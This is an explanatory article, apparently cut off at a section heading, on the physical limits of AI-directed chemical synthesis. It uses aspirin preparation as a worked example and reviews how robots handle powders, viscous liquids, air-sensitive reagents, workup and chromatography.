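# Physical laboratory constraints on AI-directed chemical synthesis

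## The steps of a synthesis and what software alone can do

Chemical synthesis means making one substance from others through chemical reactions. Chemists use it to make medicines, dyes, plastics and battery materials. They plan a synthesis on paper or on a screen, then carry it out at a bench with real solids and liquids. Chemists have used computers for the planning since the 1960s. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, now do much of it well, and attention has moved to the bench work. Coley (2026), in *AI & the Discovery of Molecules through Autonomous Laboratories*, calls the distance between designing a molecule and making it the "execution gap".

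The gap also matters for AI safety. According to a common argument, AI adds little to the danger of chemical attacks because somebody still has to do the laboratory work. Whether that is right depends on what laboratory work consists of, which can be examined with a harmless example, making a bottle of aspirin. The question is how much of this a "software-only" AI system could do, meaning one that can read, write and compute but controls no laboratory equipment and directs no person.

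### Making aspirin

Teaching laboratories often make aspirin because it takes a single reaction. The starting material, salicylic acid, already contains most of the molecule. The reaction replaces the hydrogen in one of its hydroxyl groups (an oxygen with a hydrogen attached) with an acetyl group, which comes from a liquid called acetic anhydride. A little strong acid speeds up the reaction. Choosing the route means deciding on these reactants. The route to a complicated natural product can take thirty steps, and each would need most of the work described below.

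Before a route can be carried out, someone has to write a procedure that specifies the amounts, the order, the glassware, the heating and how to tell when each stage is finished. For example, the teacher notes in the Royal Society of Chemistry's *The preparation of aspirin* start with 1 g of salicylic acid, 2 mL of acetic anhydride and eight drops of concentrated phosphoric acid, in a small flask with a hot water bath. All the apparatus must be dry because the anhydride reacts readily with water.

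Then the bench work starts. Chemists call each basic laboratory action, such as weighing, stirring or filtering, a unit operation. The student weighs the solid, measures the liquid, mixes them and heats the flask. This produces a mixture of aspirin, acetic acid, leftover anhydride and perhaps some unreacted salicylic acid.

The workup stops the reaction and separates the crude product from the mixture. In *Synthesis of Aspirin (Experiment)*, from a LibreTexts open online textbook, the student cools the flask in ice until crystals have finished forming, adds water, and uses a vacuum to pull the liquid through filter paper in a flat-bottomed Buchner funnel. The student then rinses the crystals with a few small portions of cold water and dries them by suction. Purification then removes the remaining impurities from the crude product. For aspirin, this usually means dissolving the crystals in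 a little warm solvent and letting them form again, which leaves most of the impurities in the liquid. Finally, characterisation establishes by measurement what the product is and how pure it is.

Even this beginner's reaction goes wrong in ways that a route diagram does not show. Teachers have told the Royal Society of Chemistry of failures that they traced to old anhydride, which had turned into acetic acid in the bottle. Adding a drop to water shows whether the anhydride still reacts. Sometimes no crystals appear, and the student has to scratch the inside of the glass with a rod or add a seed crystal of aspirin to start them. After filtering, as much as 40% of the mass on the paper may be water.

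The last of these spoils the arithmetic, which is otherwise simple. A mole of salicylic acid weighs 138 g, a mole of aspirin weighs 180 g, and one molecule of the first gives one molecule of the second. So for a batch that starts from 2.0 g of salicylic acid:

- 2.0 g ÷ 138 g/mol = 0.0145 mol of salicylic acid
- 0.0145 mol × 180 g/mol = 2.61 g of aspirin at most

Chemists call 2.61 g the theoretical yield. If the student ends up with 1.9 g, the percentage yield is 1.9 ÷ 2.61, or 73%. The anhydride does not limit the yield, because there is almost three times as much as the reaction needs. Doubling the Royal Society of Chemistry's amounts gives 4 mL, which is 0.042 mol using the density of 1.08 g/mL and molar mass of 102 g/mol in an Oklahoma State University worksheet.

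Now suppose the student weighed the crystals too early and 40% of the 1.9 g was water. The flask then gave only 1.14 g of aspirin, and the true yield is 44%. The division is correct in both cases, and only drying the crystals further and weighing them again can show which case is real. *Experiment 5 Synthesis of Aspirin* (2023), from the University of California, Santa Cruz, has students correct for a simpler error of the same kind by subtracting the mass of the filter paper.

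Purity has to be checked separately. Iron(III) chloride solution turns purple with salicylic acid and stays very pale yellow with pure aspirin, so a purple tinge in the crude product suggests leftover starting material. This colour test can't determine purity on its own, because the crude product may also contain water and acetic acid, which the test doesn't detect. The Oklahoma State worksheet includes a question about this limit. The Santa Cruz students go on to infrared and nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) measurements because these give evidence about the structure of the molecule itself.

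### Which steps only process information

A software-only system can choose the route, write the procedure and calculate the yield, because these steps only involve processing information. It cannot carry out physical steps such as weighing, mixing, heating, crystallising, filtering and drying.

Characterisation is partly physical work and partly software work. Somebody has to dissolve a sample, load it and run the instrument, but the result is a file that software can interpret. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry*, published in August 2026, describes tests of its model Claude Opus 5 on NMR data and on data from LC-MS, a technique that separates a mixture and measures the mass of the molecules in each part. Even an excellent interpretation of a spectrum is of little use if the sample came from the wrong flask.

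Each physical step needs an actuator to change or move the material, a sensor to detect its state, and a decision made in time to affect the outcome. In a school laboratory, one student provides nearly all of this without noticing.

| Step | Actuator | Sensor | Decision in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighing the solid | Hand and spatula | Balance | When to stop adding |
| Measuring the anhydride | Hand and measuring cylinder | Eye on the scale | Whether the liquid is at the mark, and still fit to use |
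| Heating | Hot water bath | Thermometer, eye | When the reaction has had long enough |
| Crystallising | Ice bath, glass rod | Eye | Whether to wait, scratch or add a seed |
| Filtering and rinsing | Vacuum pump, funnel | Eye | When to stop rinsing |
| Drying | Moving air | Balance, used repeatedly | When the mass has stopped falling |
| Checking the product | Hand that loads the sample | Colour test, spectrometer | Whether to purify again |

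The LibreTexts procedure shows why the last column matters. The student must wait until the crystals have finished forming before adding the water, so somebody has to look into the flask and judge when to add it. Even a perfect description of finished crystallisation, written the day before, cannot establish whether this flask has reached that point. If the judgement is wrong, the student cannot take the water back out. A computer's main limitation here is that it cannot see into the flask. Its speed is seldom a problem, because crystals grow slowly and a language model answers in seconds.

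### What counts as a physical constraint

A physical constraint is a limit on a synthesis that comes from acting on or measuring real material, not from missing information. Each constraint is specific to a set-up, meaning a person or system with certain hands, machines and instruments, so what limits a chatbot may not limit a factory.

A physical constraint is one that would remain even if the operator had every relevant fact in writing, complete and correct. If a student ruins a batch with a wet flask because nobody mentioned that water was a problem, one sentence of instruction would have prevented the mistake. But a student who has read that sentence and has no dry flask is physically constrained.

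Three other kinds of limit survive this thought experiment, though, and people often lump them in with physical constraints:

- Missing skill. Two students follow the same sheet, and one of them leaves half the crystals stuck to the glass. The remedy is practice. Some of what practice gives is tacit knowledge, the know-how that people acquire by doing and never fully write down.
- Missing permission. The supplier will not sell the anhydride to this customer, or the supervisor will not unlock the fume cupboard. The material would behave perfectly well if they did.
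- High cost. A school does not own an NMR spectrometer because it cannot afford one.

Cost is hard to separate from physical constraints because money can often buy the missing actuator or sensor, but it seems best to keep the two apart. The school's physical constraint is that nobody there can take the measurement. The price explains why and gives some idea of how hard the constraint would be to remove. Manual skill is also hard to separate from physical constraints, because only physical work requires it and a good machine can replace it.

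Drying is a nearly pure example of a physical constraint. Even a chemist who knew everything about aspirin, had long practice in making it, held every licence and had unlimited funds would have to wait for water to leave the crystals. The Royal Society of Chemistry recommends leaving them to dry overnight rather than using an oven.

The kind of limit matters because each kind has a different remedy. A better language model can supply missing information in an afternoon, but it does nothing directly to provide a missing laboratory balance.

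The first real use of AI to test the definition against is a chatbot that answers questions. When a student types that no crystals have appeared, the chatbot replies that scratching the glass may help. The student now has the missing information, but the flask hasn't changed. The chatbot has done none of the steps in the table above, so the physical constraint is total for a chatbot alone.

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by calling software tools or equipment. When an agent is connected to a robot, the constraint shrinks to whatever the equipment cannot reach or sense. The project in OpenAI's *A near-autonomous AI chemist improves a challenging reaction in medicinal chemistry* (2026) is a good test of this because the company listed what people still did. OpenAI's model GPT-5.4 proposed ways to improve a reaction that joins carbon to nitrogen, and the automated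 laboratory of the company Molecule.one ran 10,080 small reactions to test one of them. The machines provided automation, meaning that they carried out steps somebody had specified in advance, while the model had some autonomy, meaning that it chose what to do next from the system's own results.

Chemists removed one solvent from the plan because they feared it would react with some of the chemicals being compared, which filled a gap in information or judgement. They gave permission by choosing which four proposals entered the laboratory. They also helped prepare reagents and consumables, and repeated reactions by hand at bench scale, where yields rose for 11 of 14 pairs of starting materials. Only these last two tasks reflected a physical constraint. The laboratory worked in microlitres, and very small experiments can produce effects that vanish at a larger scale, so further screening could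 not have replaced the bench test.

When an AI system instructs a person, it relies on someone of uncertain skill to do the physical work and report the results in words. If the person types "the crystals look dry", the system has a description of their appearance but no measurement of their water content. A good system would ask for a second weighing, but it would still depend on the person doing the weighing properly and typing in the right figure.

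There is no sharp line between this case and the chatbot. A student who asks a chatbot one question and then decides for herself what to do is using it as a reference work. If she carries out each reply and reports back for the next, the chatbot is directing her and is no longer software-only in the sense above. The label describes how someone uses a system, so the same model can fit it and then stop fitting it within an hour.

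### Commanded, realised and observed conditions

A liquid handler is a machine that moves measured volumes of liquid between vials or the wells of a plate. Suppose the equipment is all there, the instructions are right, and an AI agent tells the liquid handler to add 1.0 mL of a reagent to a vial. Because of a bubble in the line, only 0.8 mL reaches the vial. The machine has no sensor at the outlet, so it logs 1.0 mL.

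*Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI systems that run physical experiments, distinguishes three quantities. The commanded condition is what the instructions specified, for example 1.0 mL. The realised condition is what happened in the vessel, in this example 0.8 mL. The observed condition is what the instruments reported, which is 1.0 mL here because the machine copied its command into the record.

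In their notation, *u* is the command, *x* is the realised condition and *y* is the result of the experiment. The result depends on *x*, but software that has only the log learns how *y* depends on *u*. This does no harm as long as *u* and *x* agree. When they differ, the software attributes the result to a condition that did not occur.

The damage this does depends on the reaction. In a small aspirin batch with 0.5 g of salicylic acid and 1.0 mL of anhydride, the anhydride is in almost threefold excess. A delivery of 0.8 mL still leaves more than twice what the reaction needs, so the yield would probably hardly change and nobody would notice the fault. If the short-measured liquid had instead held the limiting reactant, the one that runs out first, even a flawless reaction would give only an 80% yield. The software might then run its next ten experiments trying to fix the chemistry when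 the fault was in the delivery.

Xu and colleagues propose giving every trial a status. Their categories include a valid negative, which is evidence that an idea does not work, and an execution failure, which is not evidence about the idea. If the log is the only source of information, a trial that failed because too little reagent was delivered can be recorded as a valid negative, making a good reaction appear not to work.

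A cheap sensor would have caught the error. If the liquid is acetic anhydride, 1.0 mL weighs 1.08 g and 0.8 mL weighs 0.86 g, and an ordinary laboratory balance under the vial shows the difference immediately. But the sensor has to measure the right quantity. Xu and colleagues point out that a camera pointed at the machine may give the software no information about how much liquid went in.

A better planner could partly make up for the lack of a balance. If every vial filled from one channel gives poor results, software may well identify the channel as the likely cause, but this is a guess from a pattern that takes many runs to emerge. On the first run, the instruction was correct and the log matched it, so no further analysis of either would have revealed the missing 0.2 mL.

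### What AI does well in synthesis planning

Progress has been fast on the parts of synthesis that only involve processing information. The central task is retrosynthesis, working backwards from a target molecule one reaction at a time until only obtainable materials remain. Armstrong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report in *Strategy-first synthesis planning for complex natural products* that planning programs now solve nearly all of the older, patent-derived test sets, and that these tests no longer measure much. They built SynthEx, a system of language-model agents, for harder targets and published 3,243 routes to 1,098 natural products. In a blind comparison, expert chemists rated SynthEx's key steps on a par with those of published human syntheses.

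General-purpose models can also plan synthesis routes, given somewhere to keep track of their work. *Rachel* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) put GPT-5.5 in an environment that stores the growing route and checks each proposed step. The model completed routes for 111 of 120 benchmark targets and 24 of 25 difficult ones. A route counted as complete only if a later audit also found a source for every starting material. Without the environment, the same model completed 95 and 15. When fixed rules made the route decisions instead of the model, the score on the 120 targets fell to between 6 and 15, so the results clearly depended on the model's strategic decisions.

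It is much less certain whether the steps would work in a flask. Li and colleagues used two programs to predict the product of each step from its reactants. On a shared set of 58 benchmark targets, both programs ranked the intended product among their top ten guesses for 57.4% of the steps, compared with 71.7% for the benchmark's reference routes. For the difficult targets, the figure was 21.8%. Most of those steps may be bad, or they may only be unlike the reactions the programs learned from. Computation alone cannot determine which, and Li and colleagues state that a completed route is not a laboratory synthesis. *RetroPlanner* (2026), which describes a system that compares and reorders candidate routes, similarly states that its routes need expert review and experimental validation before any laboratory use.

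Chemists who have already worked on a molecule in the lab can better judge a proposed route to it. In *Blind tests of Claude on unpublished total syntheses* (Kamber, 2026), three professors supplied four targets that their groups had made or were trying to make but had not yet published. Three of Anthropic's Claude models each had one attempt per target, without access to the literature, and all twelve runs gave a complete route in 26 to 84 minutes. Two of the professors rated the routes at about the level of an early graduate student. Parts of several routes matched chemistry that the groups had used or explored, and some of the steps the professors doubted were ones the models had already marked as likely to fail. This is impressive for about an hour's work, but the professors were judging paper plans, some around thirty steps long, and nobody ran any of the steps as part of the tests.

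AI can plan a route and also write the procedure for carrying it out. Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Scientific Reasoning Model for Organic Synthesis Procedure Generation*, trained a model called QFANG on 905,990 reactions from patents, each paired with the sequence of actions that carried it out. QFANG turns a reaction equation into a structured list of laboratory operations. Some AI-written procedures have also been tested in the laboratory. *Collective Intelligence of Specialized Language Models*, which describes a system called MOSAIC, reports the synthesis of more than 35 new compounds. The overall success rate was 71%, according to Briefly's *Collective intelligence for AI assisted chemical synthesis*, a digest of the version in *Nature*. That is a good rate for new compounds, but more than a quarter of the attempts failed, and only laboratory work could reveal those failures.

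In a project from October 2026, Molecule.one connected Google's model Gemini 4 Argon to its laboratory and asked for a new reaction. The system planned 384 experiments in 30 minutes, according to *Искусственный интеллект ускоряет научные открытия*, a Russian-language news report. Chemists then checked and corrected the plan, and the first laboratory results were worse than they had hoped. Getting from the idea to a validated process took 31 days, according to the company's *Chemistry AI for Autonomous Discovery*.

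Coley, who has built both planning software and machines that carry out its plans, thinks AI-written recipes still lack the detail needed in the lab. He compares them to the classroom exercise in which children write instructions for a robot to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. "Dry the crystals," for example, leaves out how thickly to spread them, what to do with a lump that is still wet in the middle, and how to get the last crystals off the paper.

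## Handling solids, liquids and air-sensitive materials

Manufacturers designed much of today's laboratory automation for biology, where nearly everything is a dilute solution in water. Chemists also work with sticky powders, syrups, solvents that dissolve plastic and compounds that catch fire in air. Clumps of damp crystals, which are a nuisance to a student, are a serious obstacle to a machine, and a robot that can handle one of these materials may fail with another.

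### Powders

Powders flow unpredictably. Fine particles can lock together into an arch over a container's outlet, hold for a while and then collapse suddenly. Moisture makes them clump, and static electricity makes them cling to the spatula and the walls of the vial. A chemist weighing out 50 mg adjusts by feel, tapping the spatula, watching how much falls, tapping more lightly as the balance nears the target, and scooping a little back out if she overshoots.

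An automated powder dispenser usually has a screw or a vibrating nozzle above a balance. It feeds quickly at first, then in small pulses, and the controller stops it when the mass is right. Because the balance measures what actually arrived, the log is more reliable than that of a pipette with no sensor. However, powders that flow poorly can form an arch over the outlet and stop the feed. If the arch suddenly collapses, the dispenser overshoots the target, and a typical dispenser cannot remove the excess. Grains that cling to the rim of the vial also count towards the mass without reaching the reaction. Accuracy therefore depends on the powder as much as on the machine, and accuracy measured with a free-flowing salt is a poor guide to accuracy with a waxy drug intermediate.

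*Abstracts of papers presented at the International Symposium on Laboratory Automation*, from a 1993 meeting, describes a custom robot that Smith, Streetman and Lopez of Shell built to handle solid reagents that react with air and moisture. It filled absorbers for one particular analysis, a job that was tedious by hand. *AgentChemist* (2026) describes a more general robot, in which several AI agents plan the work, monitor its progress and control the equipment. Its developers tested it on weighing solids and on titration, which means adding a solution bit by bit until a reaction is complete. It ran for up to eight hours without human intervention. However, both tasks are convenient to automate because the robot can add a little material at a time, measure the result, and stop at a target.

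Often the easiest way to dispense a small amount of a solid is to dissolve it first. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026) describes a test at the University of Toronto of 28 small mixtures related to making an azo dye. Most of them needed 0.1 mL of a starting material at 20 millimoles per litre, which is 2 micromoles, or about 0.2 mg. A good analytical balance reads to 0.1 mg, so weighing each portion separately would have been far too imprecise. A chemist can instead weigh out a larger amount once, dissolve it, and measure the solution by volume.

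Handling a solid as a solution only works if the solid dissolves and is stable in solution. Ceramics and many battery materials must stay solid throughout, so laboratories that make them need a powder dispenser. Lee, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Toward self-driving laboratory 2.0 for chemistry and materials discovery*, describe a platform that links an automated dispenser to a furnace and an X-ray instrument, with robots carrying samples between them.

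Robertson, Shkrob and colleagues at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois needed a salt in their battery solutions (*Navigating the path to autonomy*, 2026). They chose an ionic liquid, a salt that is liquid at room temperature, so that a pipetting robot could dispense it. But ionic liquids are sticky, so the team had to change the robot's flow rates by a factor of ten, and the right rate also depended on the size of the pipette tip.

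### Viscous and volatile liquids

Pipetting robots commonly use air-displacement pipettes. When a piston draws back, the air pressure beneath it drops and liquid rises into a disposable plastic tip. Pushing the piston forward drives the liquid out. Water moves with the piston, but thick liquids lag behind it.

Quijano Velasco, Low and colleagues (2024), in *Optimization of liquid handling parameters for viscous liquid transfers with pipetting robots*, explain how a viscous liquid's lag behind the piston causes transfer errors. If the robot lifts the tip before the liquid has finished flowing in, air enters and the tip is only partly filled. During dispensing, a piston that moves too fast builds up pressure until air breaks through the liquid, which then leaves the tip in an uncontrolled burst. Makers rate these pipettes for viscosities up to about 100 centipoise (cP) because errors appear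 above that. At room temperature, water is about 1 cP and pure glycerol is around 1,000 cP.

A person using a hand pipette sees that a viscous liquid is still rising in the tip and waits. For a robot, someone has to find a pipetting speed slow enough for each liquid. Quijano Velasco and colleagues tuned the rates at which the pipette draws liquid up and pushes it out. They used four calibration liquids, with viscosities of 204, 505, 817 and 1,275 cP, and two pipettes, one in an Opentrons OT-2 robot and one from Sartorius mounted on a robot arm.

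The robot first draws up 1,000 µL at the factory speed and keeps the tip submerged until the liquid stops rising. Dividing the volume by the time gives an approximate flow rate for that liquid in that tip. The robot tries this rate for both settings, then tries the four combinations of a fast rate (1.25 times the estimate) and a slow one (a tenth of it). An optimisation program then fits a statistical model to the results and proposes the next pair of rates to keep both the error and the transfer time small.

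A balance under the receiving vial supplies the error:

error (%) = (recorded mass − expected mass) ÷ expected mass × 100

Suppose a robot should deliver 300 µL of a liquid that weighs 0.87 g per mL. The expected mass is 0.261 g. If 18 µL stays on the wall of the tip, the balance records about 0.245 g, an error of −6%. Losing the same 18 µL from a 1,000 µL transfer would give an error of less than 2%, so small volumes of thick liquids are the hardest to dispense accurately.

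With tuned settings, both pipettes were accurate to within 5% for liquids up to 1,275 cP, except when they transferred 300 µL of the two thickest liquids. Pushing the liquid out slowly mattered more than drawing it up slowly, probably because the liquid clings to the plastic. The program needed 7 to 10 rounds to find its best settings. A scientist working by intuition needed 6 to 15 and was about as accurate, sometimes more so. The program's main benefit was consistency between the two pipettes. The team later added an automated balance, which let the whole procedure run without a person timing the liquid or reading the masses.

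This is a real improvement on the 100 cP rating, and it required only a balance and some extra time, not a new pipette. However, all four liquids were Newtonian, meaning that their viscosity stays the same however fast they flow, which isn't true of paints and many polymer solutions. Quijano Velasco and colleagues also expect that some liquids will remain too thick for any air-displacement pipette. They cite an automated platform for polymer and colloid mixtures that was limited to liquids of about 136 cP or less because accuracy fell above that.

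Positive-displacement pipettes are used for thicker materials. The piston sits inside the tip and touches the liquid, with no air between them to compress. *Materials Lab Pipetting*, a guide in the trade magazine Lab Manager, recommends these pipettes for materials above roughly 1,000 cP, such as uncured epoxy resin. Quijano Velasco and colleagues call for further development of reliable, accessible automated versions.

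Volatile liquids cause the opposite problem. Lab Manager explains in another article that solvent evaporates into the air inside the tip, raising the pressure and making liquid drip out on the way to the vial. A practised chemist first draws the solvent up and down a few times to fill that air with vapour. Robot makers provide presets, such as Opentrons' *Liquid class definitions*, which gives separate flow rates for aqueous, viscous and volatile liquids that vary with the pipette, tip and volume. For one combination, the volatile preset draws up 50 µL at 50 µL per second and 200 µL at 200 µL per second, and the software interpolates in between. Presets save a lot of trial and error, but one volatile preset may not suit both ether and ethanol, which evaporate at very different rates, so users can also write their own settings.

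### Materials that air or water destroys

Some compounds react with oxygen or with traces of water, and a few ignite on contact with air. Chemists handle them in a glovebox or on a Schlenk line. A glovebox is a sealed cabinet full of nitrogen or argon, with rubber gloves fixed into its front. A Schlenk line is a set of glass tubes and taps that connects each flask either to a vacuum pump or to a supply of inert gas. *An illustrated guide to Schlenk line techniques* traces the method to 1913, when Wilhelm Schlenk studied compounds that he could make only in completely dry ether under nitrogen.

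Gloveboxes and Schlenk lines both leak. Organic solvents attack a glovebox's plastic seals, and oxygen and water diffuse through its gloves, according to the University of New Mexico's *Schlenk Line Standard Operating Procedure* (2026). On a Schlenk line, the chemist pumps the air out of a flask, fills it with inert gas and repeats the cycle several times. She greases the joints, keeps a gentle flow of gas running whenever a flask is open, and notices if a bubbler stops.

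Much air-sensitive work consists of opening and closing valves in the right order, which a computer can do very well. In *Autonomous execution of highly reactive chemical transformations in the Schlenkputer*, Bell, Boser and colleagues built a programmable Schlenk line based on the Chemputer, a modular synthesis machine that runs recipes written as code. Its vacuum line reaches 1.5 × 10⁻³ mbar, about 1.5 millionths of atmospheric pressure. If a flask reached the same pressure and the machine refilled it with perfectly pure inert gas, one cycle would reduce the oxygen from 21% to about 0.3 parts per million. A second cycle would remove almost all of the rest. Leaking joints, water on the glass, impure gas and transfers between vessels are therefore harder problems than pumping.

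Bell and colleagues handled the transfers by equipping the machine with automated glassware that handles, stores and isolates reactive compounds, with oxygen and water below one part per million. The machine carried out a range of common organometallic reactions, which make compounds with bonds between carbon and a metal. Mahjour and Coley (2024), in *Automation of air-free synthesis*, see this as addressing a considerable gap by extending automated protocols to sensitive compounds.

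*Rise of the Robochemist* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a review of laboratory robotics, mentions a machine with custom filter flasks and NMR adapters. It classes the machine with others that work well for one kind of chemistry but are limited to it and need human oversight. A laboratory without such a machine needs a chemist to do the work. *Vibe synthesis* (2026) describes VibeSyn, an AI system that makes molecules over several steps with automated equipment. The seventh step of one synthesis needed a corrosive, moisture-sensitive reagent that the hardware could not handle, so VibeSyn assigned the step to a human chemist while it continued to plan the conditions and decide what to do with the result.

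### Argonne's air-free laboratory

The Argonne project shows how much work it takes to automate air-sensitive chemistry, even when the chemistry is simple. Robertson and colleagues wanted a self-driving laboratory, in which software uses the last result to choose the next experiment for automated equipment. Its task was to find solvents that keep the charged molecules of a flow battery stable. Flow batteries store energy in liquids. The molecules react with oxygen, so the breakdown caused by a small air leak looks the same as the breakdown caused by a bad solvent. Good solvents are also slow to test because the molecules in them change very little for weeks.

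The team tried four ways to track the decay. The first, electron paramagnetic resonance, detects unpaired electrons and gave reliable results. A person used a long needle to fill each narrow tube inside a glovebox, and a Teflon seal kept air out for up to four weeks. In an earlier study, 15 combinations had taken four months of instrument time.

The team next tried a small NMR instrument with a robotic arm and room for 120 tubes. The standard plastic caps let air in, and the robot's gripper could not handle the airtight tubes that chemists normally use. The team improvised a seal from a silicone rubber cone with melted wax on top. The seal kept air out for one to three months, but a person had to make each one. The spectra also needed too much human interpretation for an autonomous system.

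Gas chromatography, which separates a vaporised mixture, also let air into the vials, because the machine's needle left a hole in the rubber seal each time it took a sample. A nitrogen-filled canopy over the instrument slowed the leak but didn't stop it. The team eventually prepared fresh vials in batches, using 160 vials for 500 injections over 50 days, which gave accurate data but was wasteful.

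Finally, Robertson and colleagues used colour to track decay. The charged solutions are strongly coloured and fade as they decay, so an optical reader can follow hundreds of small wells in one plastic plate. In the first trial, with the reader outside the glovebox, air passed through the sealing film and bleached each well from the top down. The team then put a reader and an OT-2 pipetting robot inside a glovebox. With two readers, the system could run 768 samples a week. The earlier tests, which are not directly comparable, covered 15 samples in four months.

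The plates caused more trouble. Most are made for watery biological samples, often in polystyrene. A common paint solvent attacked a polystyrene plate almost immediately, and a standard battery solvent did so over ten days. A tougher plastic resisted more of the solvents, but two others turned it cloudy within ten minutes. Glass-coated plates solved the problem but could be too expensive for long campaigns. Solvent also condensed on the seals and distorted the optical readings. This was worse in square wells, so the team needed plates with narrow round wells, which are harder for a robot to hit. Once, the robot was slightly misaligned and lifted the whole plate when it moved away to fetch more liquid.

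People obtained about 150 chemicals and removed the dissolved gas from them by hand, on a weekly schedule that Robertson and colleagues call "punishing". More than half of the chemicals had to come from outside, often from small suppliers, and obtaining them ultimately limited how fast the laboratory could work. Restocking, cleaning and waste disposal also lack good automated solutions. The software that chose the experiments found good solvents two to three times faster than a well-designed random search, but this useful gain was small compared with the effect of getting the plates to work. Robertson and colleagues conclude that the digital part is often the easiest.

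### Workup

Argonne's laboratory measured each mixture in place, as many automated screening projects do, so it never had to isolate a product. Isolating a product requires a workup, whose steps are less standard than pipetting.

| Operation | What a skilled hand does | What a machine does instead | Where the machine fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separating two liquid layers | Shakes the funnel, lets it stand, and drains the lower layer until the boundary reaches the tap | Pumps out the lower layer until a camera or conductivity sensor detects the boundary | The liquids form an emulsion with no clear boundary, or both layers look alike |
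| Filtering | Swirls and pours, then rinses stuck solid off the glass | Pulls or pushes the liquid through a built-in filter | Fine solid blocks the filter, or product stays in the flask |
| Evaporating solvent | Lowers the pressure gradually and backs off if the liquid foams | Follows a programmed ramp of pressure and temperature | The liquid foams over or boils suddenly, or solvent stays trapped in a sticky residue |
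| Crystallising | Watches for cloudiness, scratches the glass, adds a seed or changes the solvent | Cools and stirs at a set rate | No crystals form, or the product separates as an oil |

In most cases in the last column, the machine has done what its program specified, but the material has not behaved as expected. Zhu and colleagues note that people easily see when a liquid starts to boil or crystals start to form, but robots have difficulty detecting either. A spill or an oddly shaped flask can stop a whole robotic workflow.

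In the Toronto project, for example, an AI agent proposed the set of reactions, chose the order of the measurements and interpreted the results. People made every addition with hand pipettes, stopped the reactions manually, and filtered each well through a pipette tip packed with drying agent. The agent worked only on measurement, where the equipment was already automated, and Liu and colleagues leave automated preparation for a later stage.

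Other researchers have also found that the automation of purification lags behind that of synthesis. In *Abstracts of papers presented at the ISLAR*, from a 1997 robotics symposium, chemists at Zeneca Agrochemicals reported that purification had become a bottleneck now that robots could carry out syntheses efficiently. Their solution was a machine that purified 40 samples in parallel and collected ten portions of each, giving 400 portions for another robot to test. *You Only Put Your Nanoparticle* (2025), about a machine that washes nanoparticles, still describes earlier automation as concentrating on synthesis, with washing, separation and purification yet to be added.

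### Why the reaction is easier to automate

A machine can often run a reaction without monitoring it, because the recipe fixes the amounts, temperature and time in advance. If the machine follows the recipe accurately, it has carried out this step correctly even if the reaction fails. The right workup, however, depends on what the reaction produced. The same recipe may give a clean solution one day and a brown tar the next because one reagent was old, and each needs different treatment. Filtering the mixture and keeping the solid recovers a product that has precipitated but loses one that is still dissolved.

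To choose correctly, the machine also has the difficult task of identifying the material it has. Xu and colleagues describe the state of a specimen as partly hidden from the system that handles it, and note that actions use up material and often cannot be reversed. Taking a sample uses up product, and adding too much water to a mixture or pouring the wrong layer down the drain may lose all of it. Workups also share less hardware than reactions, since a stirred, heated vessel can be used for thousands of different reactions, while a workup may need a filter, a separator or an evaporator in an order that depends on the result.

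It seems that workup can be automated quite well when the chemistry is predictable. *An integrated console for capsule-based, automated organic synthesis* describes a compact machine that takes pre-packed capsules and carries out a reaction from setup to purification with little user involvement. It works because chemists developed the workup for each type of reaction in advance and packed the right materials into the capsule. Workup is still hard to automate for reactions that nobody has packaged, and those are the ones for which a chemist would most want an AI system's help.

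### Chromatography

Chromatography separates a mixture by letting a solvent carry it past a solid, usually powdered silica, to which some compounds stick more strongly than others. Chemists generally test the separation first by thin-layer chromatography (TLC). They put a spot of the mixture near the bottom of a silica-coated plate and stand the plate in a little solvent, which climbs the plate and separates the compounds. If a compound travels 2.4 cm while the solvent travels 8 cm, its R<sub>f</sub> value is 0.30. A chemist adjusts the solvent until the product has a suitable R<sub>f</sub> and is well separated from the impurities, then runs the rest of the mixture through a column of silica.

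Chemists rely largely on experience to go from a thin-layer chromatography plate to a column. Peking University's *New Progress Achieved by Professor Mo Fanyang's Team in AI for Chromatography* (2025) reports a formula connecting the two, found with statistics and machine learning. *A Chromatographic Process Design and Optimization Platform Powered by Large Language Models* (2026) describes a more automated system for one material, ginkgo leaf extract. The system's four AI agents answer technical questions, design experiments, run them on the equipment and analyse the data.

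VibeSyn has handled the harder case of an unpurified reaction product. In the eighth step of its synthesis, the system changed the solvent based on images of TLC plates. Raising one component from 40% to 50% brought the product to the right height on the plate. Adding a small amount of base reduced the smearing of the spot but didn't remove it, and a small impurity still overlapped with the product. The system stopped after three attempts because the spot was mostly product and further work would have lost material for little gain in purity.

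That was a sensible judgement, and a fixed program would have struggled to make it. Every purification loses some product. If each one lost 10%, 35% would remain after ten steps and 4% after thirty. Whether an impurity is worth removing depends on whether it will interfere with the next reaction, so a chemist cannot tell from the plate alone when it is best to stop purifying.

Preparative TLC purifies small amounts on the plate itself, without a column. The chemist applies the mixture in a thin line along the bottom of a larger plate, lets the solvent climb, and finds the separated bands, often under an ultraviolet lamp. She scrapes off the silica holding the right band, washes the product out of it, filters and evaporates. Written instructions for loading the plate and recovering the product vary widely, and students tend to learn the technique from whoever is working nearby. A machine has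 to lay down an even line, recognise a band that may be faint or curved, cut along its edge and handle the loose powder.

In 2026, Mo's team published an agentic system for preparative TLC in the *Journal of the American Chemical Society*. Liu and colleagues cite it as an example of autonomous purification, one of several recent systems that bring AI agents into physical laboratory work. They caution that these systems vary in how autonomous they are, and that an agent's involvement does not necessarily mean that a machine prepared the samples or ran the whole experiment. With plate-based purification, someone must still make the mixture, bring it to the machine and keep the machine supplied with plates and solvent, unless other equipment does those jobs.

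## Measuring what was made

A band scraped from a silica plate can contain a single pure compound that is not the intended product. The distance a compound travels up the plate is weak evidence of its identity, because many compounds travel equally far in the same solvent. To identify a product, chemists measure properties that depend more directly on its structure, and each type of instrument detects only some of them.

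### What the main instruments detect

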